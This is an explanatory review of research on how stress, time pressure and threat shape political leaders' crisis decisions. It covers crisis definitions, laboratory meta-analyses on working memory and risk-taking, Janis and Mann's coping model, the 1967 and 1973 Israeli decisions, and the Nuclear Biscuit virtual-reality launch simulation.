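# How stress, threat and personality affect political leaders' decisions in crises

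## What counts as a crisis, and how leaders' decisions are studied

Psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how government leaders judge risk and choose between force and restraint when a confrontation with another state puts them under pressure. The research matters in practice because a few people, short of sleep and information, may have only days to decide whether a country goes to war. Researchers ask whether the pressure makes leaders more reckless, more cautious, or neither, and whether it matters who is in office.

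The historical record does not settle whether leaders' stress or personality affects how crises end. Alexander George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, thought it remarkable that the confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin, Korea, the Middle East, Cuba and the Indian Ocean had all ended without a shooting war. The leaders of 1914 were also under great pressure, but their crisis ended in a world war. The difference need not be psychological. Charles Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, suggested that nuclear weapons may have kept crises from escalating, since each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. To find out whether stress or personality matters, researchers need to compare many crises, which requires them to agree on what a crisis is.

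### Two definitions of a crisis

The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had counted forty-seven international political crises between 1961 and mid-1966, yet Hermann complained that most writers either left the word "crisis" undefined or treated each crisis as unique, so a good account of one helped little in understanding the next. He proposed defining a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time to respond before it changes, and takes them by surprise.

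Hermann treated each condition as a scale and set the three scales at right angles, forming a cube with a type of situation at each of its eight corners. The North Korean attack of 1950 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 both lie near the crisis corner. After the North Korean attack, President Truman first met his advisers about it on a Sunday evening and committed American ground troops early that Friday. The Berlin confrontation of 1961 does not lie near that corner because, although the threat was grave, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of his plans for months and gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their troops. Hermann expected long bargaining between agencies and allies in a case like that.

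In a crisis, Hermann expected a few people at the top to decide and to skip the usual procedures. Because they lacked fresh information, they would rely on loose analogies with past events and on what they already believed about the adversary. Their decision would tend "toward under- or over-reaction", partly because their personalities would influence it more than usual. Since he predicted both extremes, his account doesn't support the simple idea that pressure makes leaders reckless. He also offered it as a hypothesis for later research to test.

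The largest body of data comes from the International Crisis Behavior project, which uses a different definition. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007) defines a state as being in a crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time for response and a high probability of military hostilities. The project began in 1975 under the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, and one of its aims was to test how the stress of a crisis affects the way decision-makers cope and choose (International Crisis Behavior Project, *Project Info*).

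Brecher explained the changes in a 1979 article that Boin (2008) reprinted in *Crisis Management*. He dropped surprise because leaders often see a crisis coming. Neither the Americans over Berlin in 1961 nor the Israelis in May 1967, when Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to their shipping, were surprised. He changed "short" time to "finite" time because the Berlin crisis lasted three months and the 1967 crisis three weeks. The leaders felt pressed because they knew they could not put off the decision indefinitely. His most important change was to add the likelihood of war. He set the threshold at roughly even odds, but allowed that a jump from 10% to 30% might affect a leader just as strongly.

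In his early simulations, Charles Hermann found that surprise was unrelated to either threat or time, and by 1980 he no longer considered it a necessary condition of a crisis, as *Crises in World Politics* (1982), a research note from the project, points out. Surprise may still affect how leaders decide once a crisis is under way. In *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton (2014) examined 81 crises that crossed borders and found that how surprising and urgent policymakers perceived a crisis to be helped shape how they made decisions and handled the crisis.

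A crisis is a situation in which leaders see a serious threat to basic values, a limited time to respond (days in some cases, months in others) and a higher chance of war. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* lists 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, with 1,131 cases of a state being in one.

This definition depends entirely on what leaders perceive, so two governments can face the same events while only one of them is in crisis. Researchers using an earlier version of the data found 109 such cases. A leader who is quick to see threats will presumably enter the data more often than a calm one in the same position, so some of the psychology under study also affects which cases are available to study.

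### The stress response

Acute stress is commonly defined as the reaction to a threat or demand that exceeds what one believes one can cope with (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2024, *Do stress hormones influence choice?*). Because this depends on belief, an emergency that overwhelms a newcomer may be routine for someone who has managed ten of them. A crisis therefore does not guarantee a stress response of any particular size.

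The body responds to stress in two steps. Within seconds, the nervous system triggers the release of adrenaline and noradrenaline, which raise the heart rate and blood pressure and sharpen attention. More slowly, the hypothalamus at the base of the brain sends a hormone signal to the pituitary gland just below it, which in turn signals the adrenal glands above the kidneys to release cortisol. Cortisol frees up energy and can be measured in saliva. It peaks fifteen to thirty minutes after the reaction begins, according to *Salivary alpha-amylase over cortisol ratio as a longitudinal indicator of work stress*, a study of teachers.

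The two steps seem to affect thinking differently. *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner* (Krugers and Joëls, 2025) reviews evidence that in roughly the first fifteen minutes people and animals become vigilant, fix on whatever stands out and fall back on simple habits, while more demanding kinds of thought are suppressed. An hour or more later, cortisol, by then acting through the genes of brain cells, supports flexible, goal-directed choice and the storing of lessons for next time. On this account, a president who must decide ten minutes after an alarm is in a different state from one who meets advisers two hours later, and an experimenter who tests volunteers at only one of those times misses the other state. The review draws mainly on male animals, with human studies as support, so its findings may not fully apply to leaders who decide with advisers.

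Another problem is that an acute stress response lasts minutes to hours, while Truman's decision took most of a week and the Berlin crisis took months. Over that time a leader may have many such responses, recover between them and sleep badly. Long-lasting stress works through partly different bodily processes, so Sarmiento and colleagues leave it out of their review. Laboratory findings about acute stress probably apply most directly to the first hours of a crisis and to sudden turns later in it.

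### Taking a risk and misjudging one

Researchers use "risk-taking" to mean choosing an option with more variable outcomes over a safer one, whether or not the choice is foolish. Suppose someone can either toss a coin for $100 or nothing, or take a sure sum. The toss is worth $50 on average. If the smallest sure sum the person would accept instead is $40, then $40 is their certainty equivalent. People are risk-averse if their certainty equivalent is below $50 and risk-seeking if it is above $50, and the further it is from $50, the stronger the preference. Experimenters can test whether stress changes people's willingness to take risks by checking whether it changes their certainty equivalents.

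A leader's choice is also hard to interpret because nobody tells a leader the odds. Imagine two states that dispute 100 square kilometres of land. One can accept a settlement that gives it 60, or issue an ultimatum that will win it either everything or nothing. Ignoring the losses from a war, suppose the ultimatum has a 50% chance of working, so that it yields 50 square kilometres on average. A leader who knows the odds and is indifferent to risk takes the settlement. Two other leaders might both send the ultimatum, but for different reasons. One knows the odds but likes to gamble, and would accept no less than a sure 65 instead. The other is indifferent to risk but believes there is a 70% chance that the other side will back down, which makes the ultimatum seem worth 70.

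The overconfident leader's decision and the gambler's look the same from outside, but they call for different remedies. Better intelligence about the adversary would restrain the overconfident leader but not the gambler. Stress, anger or an inflated self-image could make a leader either overconfident or more willing to gamble, and researchers cannot tell which happened from a study that records only whether the leader escalated (raised the level of threat or force). A leader's taste for risk may also change. According to prospect theory, an influential account of choice, it depends on whether people see themselves as winning or losing.

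The riskier option does not always involve more force. In October 1962, American officials believed that once the Soviet missiles in Cuba were operational, removing them would carry a real danger that some would be fired in retaliation, so waiting was risky too. A finding that stress makes people cautious would therefore not show whether a cautious president in that position would impose a blockade or hold back.

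### How large is an effect?

Researchers report most findings on these questions as effect sizes, which put the results of different studies on one scale. The usual measure of a difference between two groups is d, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. If stressed volunteers take more risks than calm ones with d = 0.2, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve, about 58% of the stressed group score above the calm group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The figure is 69% at d = 0.5 and 79% at d = 0.8. Researchers report a link between two traits as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. With groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.1.

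An effect of that size can matter across thousands of decisions but is little help in predicting a single one. When d = 0.2, a randomly chosen stressed volunteer will take more risk than a randomly chosen calm one about 56% of the time.

Small effects are also easy to miss or to get backwards. If the true effect is d = 0.2, a study with 50 people in each group has only about a one in six chance of detecting it with the usual statistical test, and about the same chance of getting a result in the wrong direction. A reliable test needs nearly 400 people per group. A meta-analysis, which pools many studies into one estimate, therefore usually deserves more trust than any single small experiment. So does a preregistered study, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. But a meta-analysis of published work is still skewed by any bias in which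 studies got published.

### Four kinds of evidence

Laboratory experiments are the best way to establish cause. The researcher randomly assigns volunteers to a stressful task or a calm one, so any later difference in their choices comes from the task or from chance. But the volunteers are rarely politicians, and they play for small sums. Results can also vary widely. Sarmiento and colleagues list five studies that used the same stressor, a speech and mental arithmetic in front of an audience, and the same game, in which each pump of an on-screen balloon earns money until it bursts. Two found that stress reduced risk-taking, two found that it increased risk-taking, and one found no difference. The reviewers suggest that differences in timing, sex and hormonal response may explain this, but small samples alone could produce much the same pattern.

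Simulated crises more closely resemble the decisions leaders face. Participants, some of them serving or former officials, act as a government or read a scenario and say what they would do. Researchers can change one fact at a time, such as the deadline or the adversary's last move. They can learn how people reason about a crisis and whether officials differ from the public, but not what participants would do if real lives were at stake and they had to answer for the decision.

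Researchers have to study real leaders without their cooperation, so they use at-a-distance measures to assess a leader's psychology from speeches, records or experts' ratings. One example is integrative complexity, a score for how far a text recognises several sides of an issue and connects them. In 1969, Charles Hermann suggested a similar approach, recovering what leaders perceived in a crisis from their public statements and memoirs and from the reports of people around them. The method's advantage is that its subjects actually held power, but its source material is a weakness because aides draft speeches, leaders speak for effect, and people write memoirs knowing how things turned out.

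Statistical studies of historical leaders link their traits or life histories to what their states did, such as how often those states entered militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These studies examine real behaviour, but leaders are not assigned to countries at random. A state that expects a war may choose a belligerent leader, and the conflict will then look like a result of the leader's temperament even though it would have happened anyway.

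None of the four closes the gap alone, and researchers have long known that the gap exists. In *Crisis Management*, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) drew 81 propositions from more than a hundred studies for the US military and noted that it was difficult to apply work done "in different contexts" to the problems of government officials. They judged fifteen areas of knowledge solid enough to guide policy, but their test of relevance was loose. A proposition that researchers had not studied in real decisions could still pass if it seemed "intuitively applicable" to Shapiro and Gilbert. They also listed as unsettled the point at which rising stress stops helping and starts to harm. No experimenter has put a sitting leader under stress and measured the result, so every conclusion about how leaders behave under pressure is an inference, either from other people or from the evidence leaders leave behind.

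## How stress and time pressure change thinking

To choose well in a crisis, a leader has to keep several options in mind, ignore irrelevant information, and drop a plan when the adversary does something unexpected. Psychologists test simple versions of these abilities in the laboratory, and the results help show which of them stress impairs.

### Memory, attention and switching

Executive functions are the mental processes behind planning and deliberate action. They include working memory, which holds information in mind and updates it. In a common test of working memory, volunteers hear a string of letters and report whether each one matches the letter they heard, say, three places earlier. Another executive function is inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response or shut out a distraction. A third is cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch rules. To test it, researchers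 ask volunteers to sort cards while the sorting rule keeps changing.

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 experiments on 2,486 people. It reports results as g, which is d corrected for small samples. A negative g means the stressed volunteers did worse than the calm ones.

| Ability | Effect of acute stress (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
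| Working memory | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Holding back a habitual response | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |

The losses are small, but they depend a good deal on the difficulty of the task. Stress had no detectable effect on easier memory tasks (g = −0.05) but impaired performance on hard ones (g = −0.30). Harsher stressors also did more harm. Shields and colleagues graded each stressor from 0 (watching a stressful video, for example) to 4 (an hour as a mock prisoner of war) and found that each step added about 0.13 to the loss of working memory. They estimated a loss of about 0.5 for hard tasks in the most carefully controlled studies. A leader weighing options against an unpredictable adversary is doing a hard task under a harsh stressor, so the larger estimates are probably the better guide.

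Stress seems to affect inhibition in two ways. Stressed volunteers were worse at ignoring irrelevant information, but better at not pressing a button when a signal told them to stop. This is weak evidence that a president under stress would be easier to distract but no more impulsive. The gain in stopping comes from a few studies, and its confidence interval nearly includes zero. It also depends on how researchers classify the tests. Dang (2017), a published commentary on the meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues, argued that several tests were in the wrong category, including one in which people repeat back a list in order, which Dang counted as a test of working memory. Shields (2017) replied that the classification followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had less support. Even if the gain is real, stopping a button press within a fraction of a second has little in common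 with calling off an air strike that took a week to plan.

The evidence on timing is less settled. Krugers and Joëls described thinking that narrows in the first minutes and becomes more flexible an hour or more later. Volunteers who take cortisol as a drug fit that pattern, with worse working memory within the first hour and better working memory after slightly more than an hour. But in volunteers under actual stress, working memory got worse the longer the experimenters waited to test it. Shields and colleagues suggest that inflammatory proteins, which the body releases more slowly than cortisol, may explain the difference. The decline under stress also faded once they allowed for how carefully each study was run, so it may not be real. Either way, these experiments give no reason to expect that an alarmed president will have a better working memory two hours later.

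The size of the cortisol rise did not predict how much performance suffered. A president's doctor would therefore learn little from a saliva sample about how well the president was thinking.

Leaders also differ from the usual volunteers, who are mostly students. In older adults, laboratory stress has shown no clear effect on executive functions overall (g = 0.07, interval −0.31 to 0.46) and, if anything, a slight gain in working memory. But most leaders in the historical record are men, and the evidence on men points towards more impairment. A 2018 experiment found that acute stress reduced cognitive flexibility only in men (*Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only*). In the pooled data, stress impaired working memory more in studies with more men, but the most careful studies also tended to recruit more men, so it isn't clear whether sex or study quality made the difference.

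### Stopping the search too soon

A small loss of memory or flexibility could have larger consequences if it changes how people look for an answer. To test this, the psychologist Giora Keinan had 101 students solve decision problems on a computer in an experiment published in 1987. Some were threatened with an electric shock they could control, some with a shock they could not control, and some were not threatened. The threatened students more often answered before considering every alternative, and they went through the alternatives in a less orderly way. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. How students scanned the alternatives was also related to whether they answered correctly.

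Keinan set no time limit, so time pressure cannot explain why the threatened students stopped early. Leaders' crises usually combine fear and haste, so an experiment that tests threat without time pressure is useful for understanding them. Its main weakness is that each group had only about 34 students, so it could easily have exaggerated the effect.

Tight deadlines can change how people compare options. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson reported experiments in which people chose between gambles, sometimes with only 25 or 15 seconds to decide. At 25 seconds people mainly worked faster. At 15 seconds they also concentrated on the most important information and began comparing the gambles one feature at a time. This can be sensible when time is short. In the researchers' computer simulations, simple rules that could be finished in time often did better than thorough comparisons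 cut off halfway.

A leader on a deadline may base a decision on whichever single consideration comes first, such as the lives of the country's own troops or the fear of looking weak. How good the decision is then depends heavily on whether that consideration is the right one.

In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton extended this idea from individuals to whole organisations in their threat-rigidity thesis. Under threat, they argued, people take in less information and rely on familiar ideas, while control passes to a few people at the top. The organisation then does more of what it already knows how to do, which works only if the new threat resembles the old ones. Charles Hermann had made much the same prediction about governments in crisis in 1969.

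Later tests have supported the claim that groups under threat use less information more than the claim that control passes to fewer people. When Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly put groups of business students through a management simulation in 1985, the groups under threat did use less information, but control did not pass to fewer people. In 1991 James Driskell and Eduardo Salas found that higher-ranking US Navy trainees became more willing under stress to take account of what others told them, which runs against the thesis. Students and trainees have no careers to protect or rivals to fend off in such exercises, so a real government may well centralise more than they did. But that may have more to do with secrecy and procedure than with stress.

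### Coping with a hard decision

In *Decision Making* (1977), Irving Janis and Leon Mann argued that much of the stress comes from the decision itself, because every option has serious drawbacks and people dread choosing wrongly. In their account, how people cope depends on how they answer a series of questions.

In Janis and Mann's model, people facing a decision first ask whether carrying on as they are is seriously risky, and carry on if it isn't. If it is, they ask whether the obvious alternative is risky too, and if it seems safe they switch to it without much thought. If both look dangerous, their response depends on whether they have any hope of finding something better. People without that hope fall into defensive avoidance. They put the decision off, pass it to someone else, or talk themselves into the least bad option and stop listening to objections. People who have hope but believe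 there is no time to search tend to panic (hypervigilance), searching frantically and seizing on whatever promises quick relief. Only people who have hope and believe there is time search carefully.

The model therefore predicts that people think best under moderate stress and worse when stress is very low or very high. It also explains why a deadline can do harm even if nobody has measured it properly. A government that believes the first side to mobilise will win also believes, in effect, that it has no time to search, whether or not that is true.

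The model has done poorly in at least one direct test. In *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, Tait (1986) surveyed executives from 263 medium-sized manufacturers that had recently opened or expanded a plant or were planning to. Of four measures of how carefully the executives had handled information, only the number of alternatives they considered followed the predicted curve, and only weakly. Opening a factory rarely causes panic, so the survey is probably a weak test of the model at the extreme levels of stress that matter for crises.

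The theory also has a logical problem. If stress arises from deliberating over a hard decision, and bad deliberation is the sign of high stress, then the theory can explain any case after the fact. A leader's panic is put down to great stress, and the evidence for that stress is the panic itself. *Understanding the Impact of Emotional Stress on Crisis Decision Making* (2022), by the US Navy intelligence officer Noel Sawatzky, tries to fix this by proposing a separate measure of stress, based on the complexity of decision-makers' thinking. It applies a revised version of the model to American leaders in two early Cold War crises, both of which ended without fighting.

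Using complexity scores as evidence of stress avoids the original circular reasoning but may introduce a smaller version of it. Researchers have used these scores to study crises, including those of 1914 and 1962, but a low score shows directly only that someone expressed a simple view. Stress is one possible cause, but the leader may also have made up their mind or be speaking to an audience that wants a plain message. If the score measures the quality of thinking, it cannot also be treated as an independent cause of bad thinking. A better test would use a sign of stress that is not itself a form of thought, such as how little a leader slept, but historians can rarely find one. Studying two crises that both ended peacefully also leaves out the cases in which stress might have done the most harm.

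### Governments that searched harder

Michael Brecher's studies of governments are less pessimistic about stress than laboratory research or Janis and Mann. In *Decisions in Crisis* (1980), he and Benjamin Geist reconstructed Israel's decisions in 1967 and 1973, comparing how ministers handled information and options during the build-up, peak and wind-down of each crisis. As stress rose, ministers generally wanted more information and consulted more people. Brecher's later work on other governments also gave little support to the idea that high stress regularly ruins decisions.

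Israel's response to the crisis of 1967 shows that a government can keep searching for options under stress even when individuals do badly. On 23 May, the day after Egypt announced that it was closing the Straits of Tiran, the Israeli chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, collapsed from exhaustion and anxiety and was out of action for about a day. The government went on working without him. It sent the foreign minister to Paris, London and Washington to find out what help it could expect. When the cabinet split evenly over going to war, it waited, and then brought opposition parties into the government. Israel attacked on 5 June, after two weeks of searching.

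Israel's leaders had far less time in October 1973. On the morning of the attack, hours before Egypt and Syria struck, Prime Minister Golda Meir refused her chief of staff's request for a pre-emptive air strike because she didn't want to lose American support. Israel's worst mistake that year was its confidence that Egypt would not attack, a belief it had formed in calmer months.

These findings can be reconciled with the laboratory results. An individual's loss of a fifth or even half of a standard deviation in working memory may not affect a government's decisions if staff write the options down, colleagues catch errors and everyone works harder because so much is at stake. But Brecher inferred stress from leaders' perceptions of threat, time and the chance of war, without measuring their physical or mental responses. His evidence also came largely from the records and recollections of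 people who had good reason to remember themselves as careful.

Some leaders may also handle stress better than others. Larsen and Stanley (2021), in *Leaders' Windows of Tolerance for Affect Arousal*, argue that each person can reason deliberately only within a certain range of arousal. Below that range people are not alert enough, and above it stress and emotion take over. Severe or prolonged stress without recovery narrows the range, and stress followed by full recovery widens it. On this theory, a leader who is often outside the range will also spread agitation to subordinates.

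Larsen and Stanley illustrate the argument by comparing how Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, and Donald Trump responded to COVID-19 in 2020. Ardern sought out scientists, planned with her cabinet and spoke plainly to the public. Trump sometimes accepted experts' advice and sometimes dismissed it, and his inner circle fought among itself. When they wrote, New Zealand had recorded 27 deaths and the United States more than 663,000. Population accounts for very little of that gap, since the United States has about 66 times as many people and would have had fewer than 1,800 deaths at New Zealand's rate.

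But the comparison cannot show that the leaders' tolerance for stress was the cause. Larsen and Stanley concede that New Zealand is a small island country that can close its borders more easily, and that the two leaders also differed in political system, personality and gender. With only two cases and this many differences, several explanations fit equally well. Nobody measured either leader's arousal, so the evidence for a narrow range is the erratic behaviour that the range is supposed to explain. Sawatzky found the same circular reasoning in Janis and Mann. Larsen and Stanley present the comparison as an illustration and leave the testing of their hypotheses to later research. A pandemic also lasts for months and carries little risk of war, so even a well-supported finding about it would need some adapting before it applied to a military confrontation.

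### Fifteen minutes in virtual reality

Staff work, consultation and second thoughts seem to protect governments, but they all take time. A president told that nuclear missiles are on their way would have almost no time. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation of that situation. They drew on interviews with former officials to design it and named it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes.

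In *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021), the journalist Julian Borger describes going through the simulation. He sat at the president's desk in the Oval Office while a muted television showed a report about Russian troop movements. A siren went off, and a military officer led him to a lift and down to an underground situation room. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic. A voice on his headset told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably heading for American missile silos, and that an attack would kill an estimated two million Americans. Meanwhile, a secret service officer was telling him about his evacuation by helicopter. It took him several minutes to remember that he could order the siren off.

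By then a general on a screen was pointing to a clock that showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds. The general said that if Borger didn't decide before it reached zero, the United States would lose all its land-based missiles. The officer then opened the briefcase and laid out three options.

- A limited strike on Russia's missile silos and its main submarine and bomber bases would kill 5 to 15 million people.
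- A full-scale strike on Russian nuclear forces would kill 10 to 25 million.
- A strike that also hit the Russian leadership and the industries that sustain its war effort would kill 30 to 45 million.

Borger asked whether the warning could be the result of a cyberattack, and his aides couldn't rule it out. An aide asked how he would face the country if he did nothing. He rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining arsenal only once missiles had landed and the attack was certain. By his own account, he then froze for the last few minutes.

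Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which supported the project. They also demonstrated the simulation to officials at the Munich Security Conference in 2020. In January 2022 they demonstrated it to members of Congress and more than 30 senior congressional staff, according to the Hamburg institute's account of the visit. Those demonstrations were not part of the research and do not show how serving politicians as a group would choose.

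Most of the participants launched. In December 2021, while the work was still going on, Kütt told Borger that the great majority had picked one of the three options and that "only very few decided not to respond". The notes to a later interview with Weiner, Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, put the share who launched at two-thirds, and add that they often escalated even after a warning that the alarm might be false. Two-thirds is well below what Kütt described. The two accounts may cover different groups of participants or count unusual answers differently. Borger's own order, to wait for impact and then strike, could reasonably count as either a launch or a refusal. In April 2025 Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of what participants did, and of the interviews afterwards, in a public archive for release that December, so other researchers should be able to do the count themselves.

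Weiner told Borger that participants felt they lacked information but also felt pressure to decide. She suspected that some of them chose a strike just to end the experience. This is close to what Janis and Mann meant by panic, in which people take whatever ends the discomfort. It also resembles what Keinan's students did when they answered before they had looked at everything. In Riles's interview, Weiner adds that people fell back on learned language and institutional habits, and thought more about protecting missiles than about saving lives, which fits the threat-rigidity thesis. Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill, so most presidents would have no practised response of their own and might well adopt the one the military had prepared.

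Weiner and Kütt conclude, in the abstract for a seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, that their results cast doubt on whether any president would meet the basic expectations of rational choice when missiles are on the way. That may be true, but the launches alone don't establish it, because someone who believes in retaliation might launch even after a month of calm reflection. The share who launched also can't be used to separate the effects of the siren, the clock, the shouting, the general and the menu of strikes, because everyone who launched in the simulation faced them all at once.

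### The clock and the menu

The deadline applies only to using the land-based missiles, though the general's warning made it sound like a deadline for responding at all. The United States also keeps nuclear missiles on submarines at sea, which would survive an attack on the silos. A president who let the time run out could still retaliate, and Borger's order relied on that.

The options presented to participants also mattered. They could refuse to launch, but none of the three sheets of paper listed that choice, so they had to think of it themselves. Weiner later tested the effect of this omission in a survey experiment, which *Scientific American* described in August 2025. Some people chose from a list of strikes, and others had an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they had that option, including some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest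 deaths. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, call the shift substantial, reporting that many people choose not to launch when they see the option and most choose some form of retaliation when they don't. Adding an option can also increase support for a strike. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026) found that people became more willing to support a nuclear strike when a deadlier one appeared beside it.

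Weiner explains her result by arguing that people in a crisis lack the presence of mind to ask for an option that nobody has offered. But her respondents were calmly answering a survey at home. If the list of options swayed them even then, at least part of what happened in the simulation probably had nothing to do with stress.

Running the simulation with four groups would test whether stress makes people more dependent on the menu of options. Two groups would face the siren and the clock, and two would get the same information in calm conditions with no time pressure. Within each pair, one group would see "do not launch" on the menu and the other would not. Suppose the extra option cut launches by 20 percentage points among the calm participants. Stress would be making people more dependent on the menu if the option cut launches by 40 points among the stressed participants, but not if it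 cut them by 20 again. Comparing the calm and stressed groups that saw the same menu would show the effect of the pressure itself.

The simulation's purpose also matters. Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons and backed the project, presented it in Munich as a first-hand look at American procedures for nuclear war. The Hamburg institute said that it shows the problem with launching on warning, before any missile has landed. The designers' choices serve that purpose. The adviser is late, the warning may be false, and a participant who tries to telephone the Russian president learns that he isn't available. Each of these could happen, but a version in which the adviser is on time and the Russian president can be reached would be just as realistic, and fewer people might launch in it.

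Even under real pressure, people don't all respond as the procedure expects. In September 1983 Soviet computers reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, went against protocol and correctly treated the alert as a malfunction, on a gut feeling. Stress is supposed to encourage this kind of quick, intuitive judgement, and here it led to restraint. One case can't show how often intuition would have that effect, and Petrov had to judge the warning, while the president in the simulation has to choose a response to it.

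Weiner proposes that any briefing present the option not to launch as prominently as the strike options. This would make sense even if time pressure turned out to have no effect.

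## Whether stress makes people take more risks

Most participants in Weiner and Kütt's simulation launched, but that does not show that the pressure made them more willing to take risks. Psychologists and economists have tested whether stress has this effect directly, by putting volunteers under stress and then offering them gambles. Some experiments found that stress made people bolder, some found that it made them more cautious, and many found no difference.

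### How the experiments work

The best-known way to stress volunteers is the Trier Social Stress Test, which Clemens Kirschbaum and two colleagues introduced in 1993. A volunteer gives a speech as if at a job interview, then does mental arithmetic aloud in front of judges who show no reaction. In *Stress and risk*, Parslow and Rose (2022) used a version for groups of up to six, who sat in a row with dividers between them. Two judges in white coats took notes while two cameras filmed. Each volunteer spoke for two minutes and did subtractions for one minute. The control group read a popular science text aloud in a low voice and counted upwards, with no cameras.

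Other researchers induce stress through pain by having volunteers hold a hand in water at 0–4 °C for up to three minutes, while the control group uses lukewarm water. Some also film and watch the volunteers, because embarrassment helps raise cortisol.

Researchers check whether the stressor worked by measuring cortisol in saliva before and after it. In Parslow and Rose's experiment, cortisol rose in the stressed group as a whole, but only 53% of its members had a clear response, compared with the usual 70–80%. Some researchers therefore analyse the "responders" separately. That weakens the experiment because, although participants are randomly assigned to face the judges, responders may differ from other people in ways that also affect how they gamble.

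Volunteers then make choices, usually for real money. Many studies use lotteries with stated odds, and others use the balloon-pumping game or a dice game in which players bet on one number or a group of numbers.

### The pooled estimate

The main meta-analysis of these studies, *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016), combined 32 datasets on 1,829 people. Stressed volunteers made slightly riskier, more reward-seeking and less profitable choices than calm ones (d = 0.17).

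Starcke and Brand found that stress increased risk-taking where taking risks was a losing strategy (d = 0.26) but had almost no effect in other situations (d = 0.01). Psychological stressors such as public speaking had an effect of 0.19, while physical ones such as cold water had an effect of 0.09 that could have been due to chance. Starcke and Brand found no significant influence of age, gender, hormone response or the time between the stressor and the decision.

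The dice game helps explain why the kind of decision matters. A right guess wins money and a wrong guess loses the same amount. Betting on a single number offers the biggest prize, but that number comes up only one time in six, so a player who keeps betting on it will lose heavily. A volunteer who does this may enjoy risk or may have failed to work out the odds. Shields and colleagues found that stress impairs working memory and flexibility, so bad reasoning could produce the whole effect without any change in people's taste for risk. The near-zero result in the other situations fits that explanation.

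The data sets were also small, averaging about 57 people each. If half of those people were stressed, the difference between the groups would have to reach about d = 0.5 to be statistically significant, three times the pooled estimate. A statistically significant effect in a study of that size is therefore probably exaggerated.

### Errors that look like boldness

Parslow and Rose tried to separate people's taste for risk from their mistakes. They preregistered the experiment and tested 194 students, more than in almost any earlier study. Each student made 20 choices between two coin tosses, which show how mistakes can be confused with a taste for risk.

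In one list of ten choices, the safer toss always paid 30 tokens for heads and 50 for tails, with each token worth 20 euro cents. The riskier toss paid 5 for heads and an amount for tails that rose from 60 in the first row to 220 in the tenth. The safer toss was worth 40 tokens on average. The riskier one was first worth more in the third row, where it paid 5 or 80 and so averaged 42.5. Someone who cared only about the average would therefore choose the safer toss twice and the riskier one eight times. A cautious person might choose the safer toss eight times, switching only when the riskier one paid 170 for tails.

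The table gives the average number of safe choices, out of ten, that an experimenter would record if both of them sometimes clicked the wrong button.

| | No errors | Error in 1 choice in 10 | Error in 2 choices in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person indifferent to risk | 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Cautious person | 8 | 7.4 | 6.8 |

If stress doubled the cautious person's errors from one in ten to two in ten, their average number of safe choices would fall from 7.4 to 6.8. An experimenter who only counted safe choices would conclude that stress had made them bolder, although their taste for risk was the same. Errors move everyone's score towards five, the average for someone choosing at random. Most volunteers are cautious (the calm students chose the safer toss 63% of the time), so in lists like these, extra errors would usually look like a greater willingness to take risks.

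Researchers can detect errors in people's choices, however. Someone who prefers more money to less should not choose the riskier coin toss when it pays 90 for tails, then go back to the safer toss when the riskier one pays 110 for tails. Parslow and Rose counted these reversals and fitted statistical models that estimated errors and taste for risk together. Only two of the 16 similar studies they reviewed had discussed the problem.

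The researchers had expected stress to increase both risk-taking and errors, but it increased neither. Stressed students made an average of 13.16 safe choices out of 20 and calm students made 12.67, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.30). Stressed students also reversed themselves slightly less often, 1.63 times on average compared with 1.99 (p = 0.22). The models gave similar results.

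The difference in safe choices is equivalent to a d of about 0.15 towards caution. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.43 towards caution to 0.13 towards risk, so it narrowly excludes Starcke and Brand's pooled estimate of 0.17 towards risk. This is only weak evidence against that estimate, because an experiment of this size had only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect that small.

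Parslow and Rose also calculated that their data were 12 times more likely if stress had no effect than if it increased risk-taking. That comparison assumed that any effect of stress had an even chance of exceeding d = 0.7. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large increase in risk-taking, but weak evidence against a small one.

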